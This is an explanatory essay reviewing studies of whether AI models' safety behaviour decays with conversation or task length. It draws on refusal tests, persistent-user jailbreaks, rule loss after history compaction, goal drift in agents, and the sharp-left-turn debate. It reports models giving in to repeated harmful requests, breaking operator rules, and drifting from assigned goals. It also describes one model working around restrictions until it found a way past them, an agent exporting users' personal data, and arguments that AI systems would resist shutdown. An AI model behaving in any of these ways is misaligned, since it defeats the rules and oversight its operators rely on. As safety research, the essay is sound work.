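In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They used AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. All the tools are simulated. The researchers chose the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that any decline would come from input length. They then inserted up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text after the task description. The table shows the results for padding made of random tokens.

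| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 40% or 10% | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum length | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

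The table gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast because the paper is inconsistent. The abstract says the model's refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section says it halved, which would leave it at about 40%. The results section also describes the decline as gradual, beginning after 5,000 tokens of padding, so the drop was probably not sudden whichever figure is right.

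Grok's competence fell suddenly, while its refusals seem to have declined gradually. The model accepts inputs of up to 2 million tokens, but its performance on harmless tasks dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. An agent that cannot complete a harmless task cannot complete a harmful one either, so fewer refusals at 200,000 tokens did not make Grok more dangerous. The risk would be greater below 50,000 tokens, where refusals had begun to fall and the agent could still complete tasks. In that range, however, its score on harmful tasks stayed close to its score without padding.

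The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is not clear evidence of safety either, because the model was also failing more of the harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than at 200,000, although its competence had continued to decline. An evaluator extrapolating from the shorter inputs would have expected more refusals.

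The position and type of padding also affected performance. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task description instead of after it, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the point where the agent began to act. GPT-4.1-nano also performed better with padding made of ordinary prose than with random tokens. The researchers did not test code or tool output, which often make up long inputs in real use. Some agents refused only after they had begun a task, and these late refusals became relatively more common as length increased, especially in Grok. The refusal rate counts late and immediate refusals equally, although an agent that refuses late may already have gathered information that a harmful user wants.

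The study covered only four models. GPT-4.1-nano judged the refusals of three of them, including its own, and the researchers accessed most of the models through an intermediary that may apply its own safety filters.

Refusals may depend more on what a model has to infer from a long text than on the text's length. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that, at the shortest length, 15 models responded safely to 100% of openly harmful requests but on average to only 52% to 60% of requests whose harm they had to infer. At 64,000 tokens, the rates fell to 95% for openly harmful requests and 40% to 45% for the others.

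### Refusals in longer conversations

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) simulated a user who keeps pursuing one harmful request after being refused. A second copy of the tested model played the user. They tested three open models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about building weapons. Another model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

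The researchers define depth as the number of messages after the opening request, counting both sides. The model's first reply is at depth 1, its sixth at depth 11 and its fifty-first at depth 101. For conversations up to depth 11, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch. This produced a tree with $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ complete paths, and they built ten such trees for each model and request. A full tree to depth 101 would have been too large, so they sampled 2,500 single conversations of that length for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the judge labelled safe.

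| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The three columns average about 96%, 49% and 30%. The share of safe replies fell by about 9 percentage points per reply between the first and the sixth, but by only 0.4 points per reply after that. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion per reply as it did at first, almost no replies would have been safe by the fifty-first. Salmani and Lewis put the start of the decline at depth 3 or 4, around the second reply.

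This is nearly the opposite of an abrupt failure, because the models began to weaken almost immediately. Testing only the first reply would have missed the problem, but testing three or four would have revealed it. Accumulated error does not explain the curve, because the judge scored each reply separately and did not require the whole conversation to be safe. The chance that every reply in a conversation is safe must be lower than these figures, and a persistent user may need only one unsafe reply.

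As the conversations grew longer, the model also faced more repetitions of the request, and its history contained more of its own concessions. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful, with about half or more labelled safe after depth 30 to 40, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. The wording of the latest message therefore cannot explain the whole decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model that has already given in may keep doing so, but they did not isolate this cause. They also caution that a harmless-looking follow-up question can still serve the original harmful purpose.

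Two requests are too few to estimate how common such a decline is, and all three models are small by current standards. The judge, Llama Guard, may also have become less accurate as the conversations grew. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that safety classifiers detect less unsafe content as the input grows from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. If Llama Guard missed more unsafe replies late in the conversations, the true decline would be steeper than the measured one, and the judge's errors would explain part of the flattening after the sixth reply.

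### Rules that exist only in the context

Developers train models to refuse requests about weapons, but many of an agent's limits, such as an employer's rule against sending email outside the company, are only text that the agent reads at the start of a job.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) measured how well agents keep to such rules as a conversation gets longer. The agents investigated a fault in a web application, and at the second turn they read a file with eight formatting rules. Five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points, and three were requirements, such as including a certain incident number in every response. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, a message asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked which rules the report followed. The table shows how often four models obeyed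 the ban on bullet points, with about 30 trials at each point.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral lost about 4.5 percentage points per turn up to turn 13 and about 1.4 per turn afterwards. The decline began early and then slowed, as with the persistent user. Qwen's decline looks similar, Nemotron's results fluctuated without a clear trend, and Gemma did not decline.

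Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The results only partly support this, because most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 87% or more in every model. Qwen often ignored a requirement to end each response with a fixed tag. A request for a long, structured report invites bullet points, so how strongly a task encourages breaking a rule may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition.

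Earlier violations may also have caused later ones, since a model that had used bullet points once could copy them from its history. Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them exactly and safety training does not cover them. It is untested whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

Another experiment did find a sudden change in how well agents kept to their rules. When an agent's history gets too long, the software that runs it often replaces the older part with a short summary, a step called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether rules survive it. In each trial, an agent received a rule, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that broke the rule. With the full history in view, none of seven models ever complied with the request. After a single compaction, they complied in 30% of trials. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash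 and Kimi-K2.5 and 0% for GLM-5.1. (Agents that had never received a rule complied in 47% of trials.)

The agents broke the rule because the summary often left it out. In 81 trials that Chen checked with three other models as judges, the agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary did not. In a further test of GLM-5.1 alone, the model never broke the rules when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke them 60% of the time when the summary omitted them, and stopped breaking them when the same summary included them. GLM scored well in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries, since it broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's.

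The change happens abruptly when the software compacts the history, at a length that a developer has chosen and can look up, so it has little in common with an adder's failure at six digits. The repair is also simple. The violations disappeared when Chen reinserted the text of the rule, about 47 tokens, after each compaction. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit on summary length fell from 300 words to 15.

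Trained values were much less vulnerable than company policies. Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, and violations of these rose from 0% to 50%. The other four covered things that models often refuse to do without instruction, such as revealing a customer's social security number, and violations rose by only 6 percentage points. An agent that has forgotten a company policy has no other reason to follow it, but its training still gives it a reason not to leak private data.

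### Assigned goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep to a goal over a long task. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, buying and selling stocks in steps that each represented three months. The system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, assigned a goal such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Other messages pushed the agent towards a competing goal such as profit. The researchers call a departure from the assigned goal goal drift, and one of their scores for it is

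$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the test. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, the score is 0.2. A second score measures whether the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

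In one test, the agent received emails and news articles over 30 steps urging it to depart from its assigned goal. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models had final scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. More emphatic instructions nearly eliminated the drift.

The test that varied length most directly was harder for the agents. The system prompt told them to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, and then to return to reducing emissions. All four models drifted more after longer periods of seeking profit, up to 64 steps, but at very different rates. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest version it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold.

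To find out why drift grew with length, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was almost always much lower, so distance from the original instructions could not have been the main cause. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own past actions with meaningless text. Drift rose as the number of these responses grew, which suggests that agents imitate whatever they appear to have been doing. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. The explanation fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models made more mistakes when their history already contained some.

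Newer models do much better on the original test but can still continue drift that is already in their context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the 30 steps of pressure with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had the newer models take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting usually recognized the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it reliably.

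An evaluator who saw a flat line at zero for 30 steps would have expected the next 10 steps to go well too. In that respect, this result is closer to an abrupt failure than any other in these studies of goals. But a change in the content of the history exposed the weakness, and the model might never have produced that change by working for more steps. In practice, an agent could inherit such a history if a weaker model did the first part of the job.

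Length still seemed to make a difference. In another takeover test, GPT-4o mini worked on a temporary goal for either 16 or 32 steps before another model took over. After 16 steps, both GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently eliminated their drift within ten steps. After 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Testing two lengths cannot show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. Many of the models that failed invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited, so they were pursuing the right goal incompletely. Most models also recovered better in a second simulation, in which the agent prioritized emergency room patients, so the results may depend heavily on the task.

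Menon and colleagues also found that some models' own past behaviour outweighed an explicit instruction. They let the models act for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to assign the opposite goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to follow the new goal. Claude usually switched when it could reason first.

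*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest rise in violations over a task. Coding agents received 12 programming requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code urged it to check again for security. An automated judge looking for deliberate violations found none from GPT-5 mini at the start and a 100% violation rate by the ninth request. A simpler program that searched the code for the login check showed the same trend with slightly more noise.

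These figures are averages over ten runs, so, like averages over repeated training runs, they could hide sudden switches by individual agents at different steps. The requests came in random order, so one difficult request near the end cannot explain the rise. But the comments accumulated along with the requests, so the agents may have been responding to more arguments rather than a longer task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the instruction in this experiment. Grok Code Fast 1 broke it every time in one run and never in the other runs.

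GPT-5 mini also moved in a direction that many developers would welcome. It gave up an instruction to save time because the comments appealed to security, a value it had probably learned in training. It drifted little in the reverse experiments, where the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience. When Saebo and colleagues set usefulness against privacy, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy and rarely away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, sometimes exporting users' personal data after being told to make it anonymous.

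Goals assigned in a prompt may be a poor guide to how trained values behave over long tasks. Arike and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, which tested only assigned goals. In the coding experiments, agents sometimes broke the assigned instruction because a trained value overrode it. A test that counts only broken instructions would record these cases as failures of the agent's values, although its trained values had held.

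### A long-running model in use

The tasks in these experiments lasted at most a few dozen steps, while some agents now work for hours or days. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model covers use closer to this. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes until it found a way around it. In some cases each action looked acceptable by itself, but the whole sequence led to something the user would not have approved. Checks on single actions missed these cases, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the entire run and can pause it.

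OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the unwanted behaviour came from forgetting instructions. The post does not say how much the training helped or at what lengths.

The account describes incidents without giving rates, so it cannot show whether the model's behaviour worsened gradually or suddenly. That would require knowing how many runs of each length took place and how many of them went wrong. Even if one in every 10,000 actions were unwanted, at a constant rate, about 1% of runs with 100 actions would contain at least one, compared with 63% of runs with 10,000 actions. An evaluation of 50 separate 100-action runs would have a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong.

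The model's persistence also makes short and long runs harder to compare, because a run that continues after meeting a restriction reaches situations that a short run never does. The difference between them may therefore come from what the model encounters. The incidents include only those that people or monitoring systems noticed, so there may have been others.

The later improvement is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but by then it had changed the model's training and the monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. That test measured how well the safeguards worked, so it doesn't show how often the model misbehaved at different points in a run.

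A developer with complete records could find out whether unwanted actions become more frequent gradually or abruptly during long runs. It could count unwanted actions per thousand actions in the first hour, the second hour and so on, with separate counts for each kind of work. If the rate rose slowly, shorter runs could give some warning of the increase. If the failure were abrupt, the rate would stay low for many hours and then jump.

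## Whether capability cliffs are a precedent for value failures

Tests of refusals and assigned goals have found few sudden failures so far, so the worry that a model's values might fail abruptly rests mainly on an analogy with arithmetic and similar tasks. The argument below is a reconstruction of that analogy. The closest essays to it, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, use human evolution as their main example rather than experiments on length generalization.

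1. A transformer can be almost perfect throughout its training range and fail sharply just outside it, and tests inside the range may give no warning.
2. Developers train value behaviour into the same kind of network by the same kind of method, adjusting its weights until its outputs on many examples score well.
3. Models in use will meet situations outside the range of their training and tests, in some respect that affects values as length affects addition.
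4. Whatever makes skills fail abruptly outside the range also acts on value behaviour.
5. The model will still be competent when its value behaviour fails.

If all five premises hold, a model's values could pass every test and then fail abruptly and dangerously in use. Experiments support the first premise, though mostly for small models trained on one task. The second is true but gives the argument little support, because the same method also produced models that could count almost without error to twice their training length. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last three premises.

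The argument can have a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that good results inside the tested range do not prove good results beyond it. The strong one is that an abrupt value failure is likely. Bayes' rule shows what separates them:

$$\frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(G \mid T)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(T \mid C)}{P(T \mid G)}$$

Here $C$ means that the model has learned a rule that stops working just beyond the tested range, $G$ that it has learned a rule that works everywhere, and $T$ that it passes every test. The model would pass with either rule, so the last fraction is 1 and passing doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought $G$ was nine times as likely as $C$ before testing should still think so afterwards.

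Capability cliffs establish the weak conclusion, because they are real cases of $C$ that passed the tests. The strong conclusion also requires a reason to think $C$ is likely. Repeated experiments provide that reason for models trained to add with the simplest position encoding. Nobody has a comparable record for values, so people argue from general considerations about how goals and skills develop.

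### The case that skills carry over further than values

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that if a system were powerful enough to kill its operators, they could not let it try, observe the result and correct it. They would have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He expects the two kinds of conditions to differ greatly, because a more intelligent system has more options and more ways of thinking about them. A system might seriously consider overpowering its developers only once it expected to succeed, and no earlier test would have put it in that position.

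Yudkowsky also expects many such problems to appear at about the same time, after a rapid gain in capability. This is an argument for abrupt failure, but of a different kind from an adder's. An adder's weights stay fixed while its inputs get longer, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind a system that itself becomes more capable, which is closer to the emergence of new abilities in larger models. His point about real opportunities does apply to a model with fixed weights, since it could meet its first such opportunity after release.

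Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, gives a reason to expect a system's skills to generalize further than the goals its developers intended. Accurate reasoning is useful in almost every environment, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. But good reasoning can serve any goal, and he sees nothing similar that would draw a system's goals towards the intended ones. Yudkowsky similarly argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct a goal that fits all the training cases and differs from the intended one elsewhere.

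Yudkowsky thinks that an intelligent system with goals will tend to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve them once it is off. He says that training it to accept shutdown is like teaching a system that has learned arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The exception might survive on problems like those in training, but he expects it to break on very different ones. In this example, only the trained exception fails. In capability cliffs, the arithmetic itself failed, so they are poor evidence for his claim. They are not evidence against it either, because he and Soares are talking about systems whose skills have already begun to generalize widely.

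Soares describes an imaginary company that trains an AI to let itself be switched off in games and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy, but then the system's abilities improve suddenly and it stops behaving well. He says in advance that good answers to moral questions would not be much evidence either way, and he concedes that sceptics of his view may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late. His hypothesis and its rival predict the same test results, so his confidence has to come from other evidence. Much of it comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but their descendants invented condoms rather than pursuing that aim deliberately once they understood enough to do so.

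Laboratory experiments have produced goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the best-known example. It uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can practise on many different ones. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

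The researchers then placed the coin elsewhere. The agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the far end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

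Shah and colleagues (2022) give further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained beside an expert partner that did so, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and received penalties. In another, a language model had seen examples in which it needed to ask the user for a missing number before doing a calculation. When no number was missing, it still asked a needless question.

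These experiments support the fifth premise better than any capability cliff does, because the agents kept their skills. They provide less evidence about abruptness, because the basic CoinRun test compares levels with the coin at the end and levels with the coin elsewhere, without a graded series in between. A tester who thought of moving the coin would also have found the fault at once. A CoinRun agent was trained only on the game, so it has no other clue that the coin is what matters, whereas a language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

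### The case that values carry over at least as far

That last difference is central to the opposing view. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, so judgement should remain reliable further from the training data. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Much language model training also relies on a reward model, which scores another model's outputs in place of a human judge. The reward model is often only a small addition to a large model, which suggests that the large model already represents most of what the judgement requires. Human writing discusses values extensively, so a model learns about them while learning about everything else.

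Millidge adds that uncertainty is less of a problem for values than for skills. If a cautious system is uncertain whether an outcome would be good, it can treat the outcome as bad, which usually does little harm. A system that has to build a bridge without the skill to do so has no such safe default.

Most of these arguments concern whether a model will understand values, and the pessimists largely grant that it will. The dispute is over whether training makes the model act on that understanding. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Training tends to find simple solutions, which the post says does more to keep a model acting intelligently in new conditions than to keep it acting well. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how developers could instil values in the parts of a system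 that act without planning. He also warns that a model that optimizes hard against its reward model may find errors to exploit.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the comparison with evolution. ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's term for the point at which abilities leap ahead.) Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, and only slow genetic changes remained. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at two a second. If culture preserved one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On his account, human abilities leapt ahead because culture suddenly made use of learning that had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training the model itself, so they have no similar loss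 to recover.

Another of Pope's objections bears more directly on generalization cliffs. He argues that each person's brain today learns afresh in modern surroundings. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two training runs on different data, whereas a cliff appears when a single trained model is given new inputs. If he is right, the history of human values is weak evidence about what a trained model will do outside its training range.

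Pope also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. This is a forecast, though he says researchers could and should test the pairs. Most of the advances, such as better-chosen training settings, are modest compared with the leap Soares describes. Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values.

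Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the principle that people should stop citing evolution once they understand its mechanism and find that it doesn't apply to AI. Applied consistently, that principle would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. The same issue arises for transformers trained on addition, because researchers understand some of the mechanisms behind their failures, such as unfamiliar positions, and these may have no counterpart in values. The failures still show that a model with perfect scores can have learned a narrow rule, but they are poor evidence of how often that will happen elsewhere.

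In his January 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to be a good analogy. He instead imagines a designer who gives humans drives for things like food and company, tests them in ancient Africa and returns after 100,000 years. She finds video games and hormonal birth control, which her tests could not have included because people had not yet invented them. Humans changed their own circumstances by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Byrnes thinks Pope accounts for generating ideas but neglects selecting and building on them.

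Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI systems could not yet do all of this by themselves to any significant degree, so their good behaviour could not show what would happen to a system that could. He leans towards pessimism but expects the change to take longer than a single training run, which would make it less abrupt than Soares describes.

### What would play the part of length

Addition problems have an obvious scale, the number of digits, which researchers can vary one digit at a time. Value behaviour has several possible scales, with different properties.

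| What increases | Do the weights stay fixed? | Can a developer increase it in small steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a conversation or task | Yes | Yes |
| Real opportunity to do serious harm | Yes | Only in simulation |
| New options that the system discovers for itself | Not always | Only partly |
| General capability | No | Yes, unless it jumps between models |

Researchers have mostly tested the first of these, and the declines they found tended to start early or be gradual. Yudkowsky's argument is about the second and fourth, and Byrnes's is mainly about the third. A model's good behavior in very long conversations may therefore not be decisive evidence to either of them.

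The analogy is weaker because situations that test a model's values don't vary along a single scale, as length does, so "just beyond the training range" has no clear meaning for them. Suppose a situation has ten independent features, and training covers the most common 90% of cases for each. Only about 35% of situations are then inside the range on all ten. If a model's values collapsed whenever any one feature was outside the range, assistants would misbehave in most conversations, and they don't.

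An assistant's success in everyday new situations may not be very reassuring, because most features of a situation are irrelevant to values. CoinRun agents handled new levels that differed from the training levels in many ways, but failed when the coin was moved. A developer who doesn't know which feature matters could vary a hundred others and learn nothing about it. Similarly, in the parity experiments, accuracy collapsed when strings had an unfamiliar number of 1s, even though every string was the same length.

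### Whether value judgements tolerate small errors

Transformers fail easily at parity because misreading one symbol reverses the answer. Many value judgements seem more forgiving. A request for help with a nerve agent usually contains several signs that it is harmful, and a model that misses one of them can still refuse. The table compares a judgement that needs every step to be right with one that follows the majority of several independent signs, assuming each step or sign is right 90% of the time.

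| Steps or signs | Every step must be right | Majority of signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.1% |
| 11 | 31% | 99.97% |
| 25 | 7% | Over 99.99% |

A judgement that depends on a chain of steps becomes less reliable as the chain grows, whereas one that weighs many signs together improves with more of them. If refusals are judgements of the second kind, the errors that ruin long chains of reasoning should affect them little. Hahn and Rofin's proof that transformers computing highly sensitive functions are fragile would not apply either. Millidge's cautious default would also help, because the model would refuse in doubtful cases.

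A majority vote tolerates scattered errors, but it can still fail abruptly when the errors share a cause. With 101 independent signs that are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right in about 98% of cases. If something lowers the reliability of every sign to 40%, the vote is right in only about 2% of cases. A request in an unfamiliar setting, or from someone who has learned to disguise harm, could make most of the signs less reliable at once. So premise 4 could also hold for judgements that are nothing like parity, though for a different reason.

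Some value judgements also hinge on a single detail. An agent that may delete files in a test folder, but not in the live one, has to get one word right. In other cases, a model has to combine facts to recognise that a request is harmful, and Fu and colleagues found that models were much less safe on such requests even in short contexts. Transformers also struggle with some yes-or-no judgements about a finished string, such as parity. Judging whether something is good may usually be easier than working out how to achieve it, but that doesn't show that a model will keep judging correctly in unfamiliar conditions.

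### Whether competence survives the failure

A transformer that fails at six-digit addition has lost the ability to add numbers of that length. If long tasks damaged a model's values in the same way, the model would probably also lose the competence it needed to do much harm, just as Grok 4 Fast became less competent at long context lengths. A dangerous failure would look more like the one in CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin at the end of each level still ran skillfully to the end when the coin was placed elsewhere.

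Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A value near 0 means that the model fails in the same way every time, and a value near 1 means that its failures are inconsistent. They associate consistent failures with the pursuit of a wrong goal and inconsistent ones with something like an industrial accident.

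Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, fixing software bugs, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. In all of these settings, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. When Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about being disconnected many times, it gave a different response nearly every time.

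As Qwen3 models got larger, they became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these transformers reduced bias faster than variance. They conclude that larger models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

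Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This helps with exam questions but not with actions an agent cannot undo. If the general finding holds for much longer tasks, failures should look more like confusion than the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, which would count against premise 5. The reported increases are also mostly steady rather than cliffs.

The measure needs careful reading, though. In the software tasks, it depended on which automatic tests the model's code passed. For a single test that the code passes with probability $p$, the definition works out as

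$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

so incoherence is $p(1-p)/(1-p) = p$, which is simply the pass rate.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The coherence score measures how consistent a model is between runs, but danger depends more on how purposeful the model is within a run. A model that always fails a test because the task is too hard scores as perfectly coherent, though it isn't pursuing any wrong goal. An agent that competently disables its monitoring in half of its runs and behaves well in the others scores 0.5, though it could have carefully planned each bad run.

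Several critics raised related objections soon after the paper appeared. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, says the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. He also argues that the experiments could not have justified the paper's conclusions about future alignment even if their results had been the opposite. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues for separating kinds of incoherence that have different causes and remedies.

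Hägele and colleagues note a limit that matters more for the comparison with CoinRun. Their tasks had clear targets, and they believe the models' training objectives fitted those targets well. They worry that if developers train on a badly specified objective, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. CoinRun shows that consistent bias can arise even when the reward is correct, if the training levels leave the goal ambiguous. An agent that always ran to the far end would have an incoherence of zero.

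OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also suggests that competence can survive, because finding ways around restrictions takes skill. Even if the model had forgotten its instructions, it could still do the task. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for some value failures, and the evidence for this is independent of the addition experiments.

### Whether examples can fill the gap

The most dependable fix for capability cliffs was to add longer problems to the training data, often only a few. Adding the missing cases to training also helped with the CoinRun failure. Both fixes were possible because the researchers could produce the missing cases and knew the right answers.

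Yudkowsky argues that this will not work for the cases he cares about most. Developers cannot safely give a powerful system a real chance to overthrow them. They could simulate one, but he expects training on a toy version to produce a fix that fails when the system becomes much more capable. To prepare for all such problems, developers would have to predict them, reproduce them early in the right form, and find solutions that still worked later. A system might also behave well in the simulation only because it recognized it as one.

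However, people can describe situations they cannot create. Byrnes, summarizing the optimists' case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, remarks that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A model can learn that attitude from text without seeing an example of the act. The models in the arithmetic experiments had no such help, because they were trained on sums without any explanation of what addition is.

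Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on artificial documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Two models then given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. The researchers also report that the method substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents.

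This result suggests that developers can influence how values extend to new cases without training on each one. But it also means that the alignment examples alone had not determined the models' values, just as the training levels in CoinRun had not determined the agents' goal. And the approach doesn't always work, since the effect of a similar training stage at OpenAI did not extend to realistic tests. OpenAI described its results as early and hoped that other versions of the method would generalize better.

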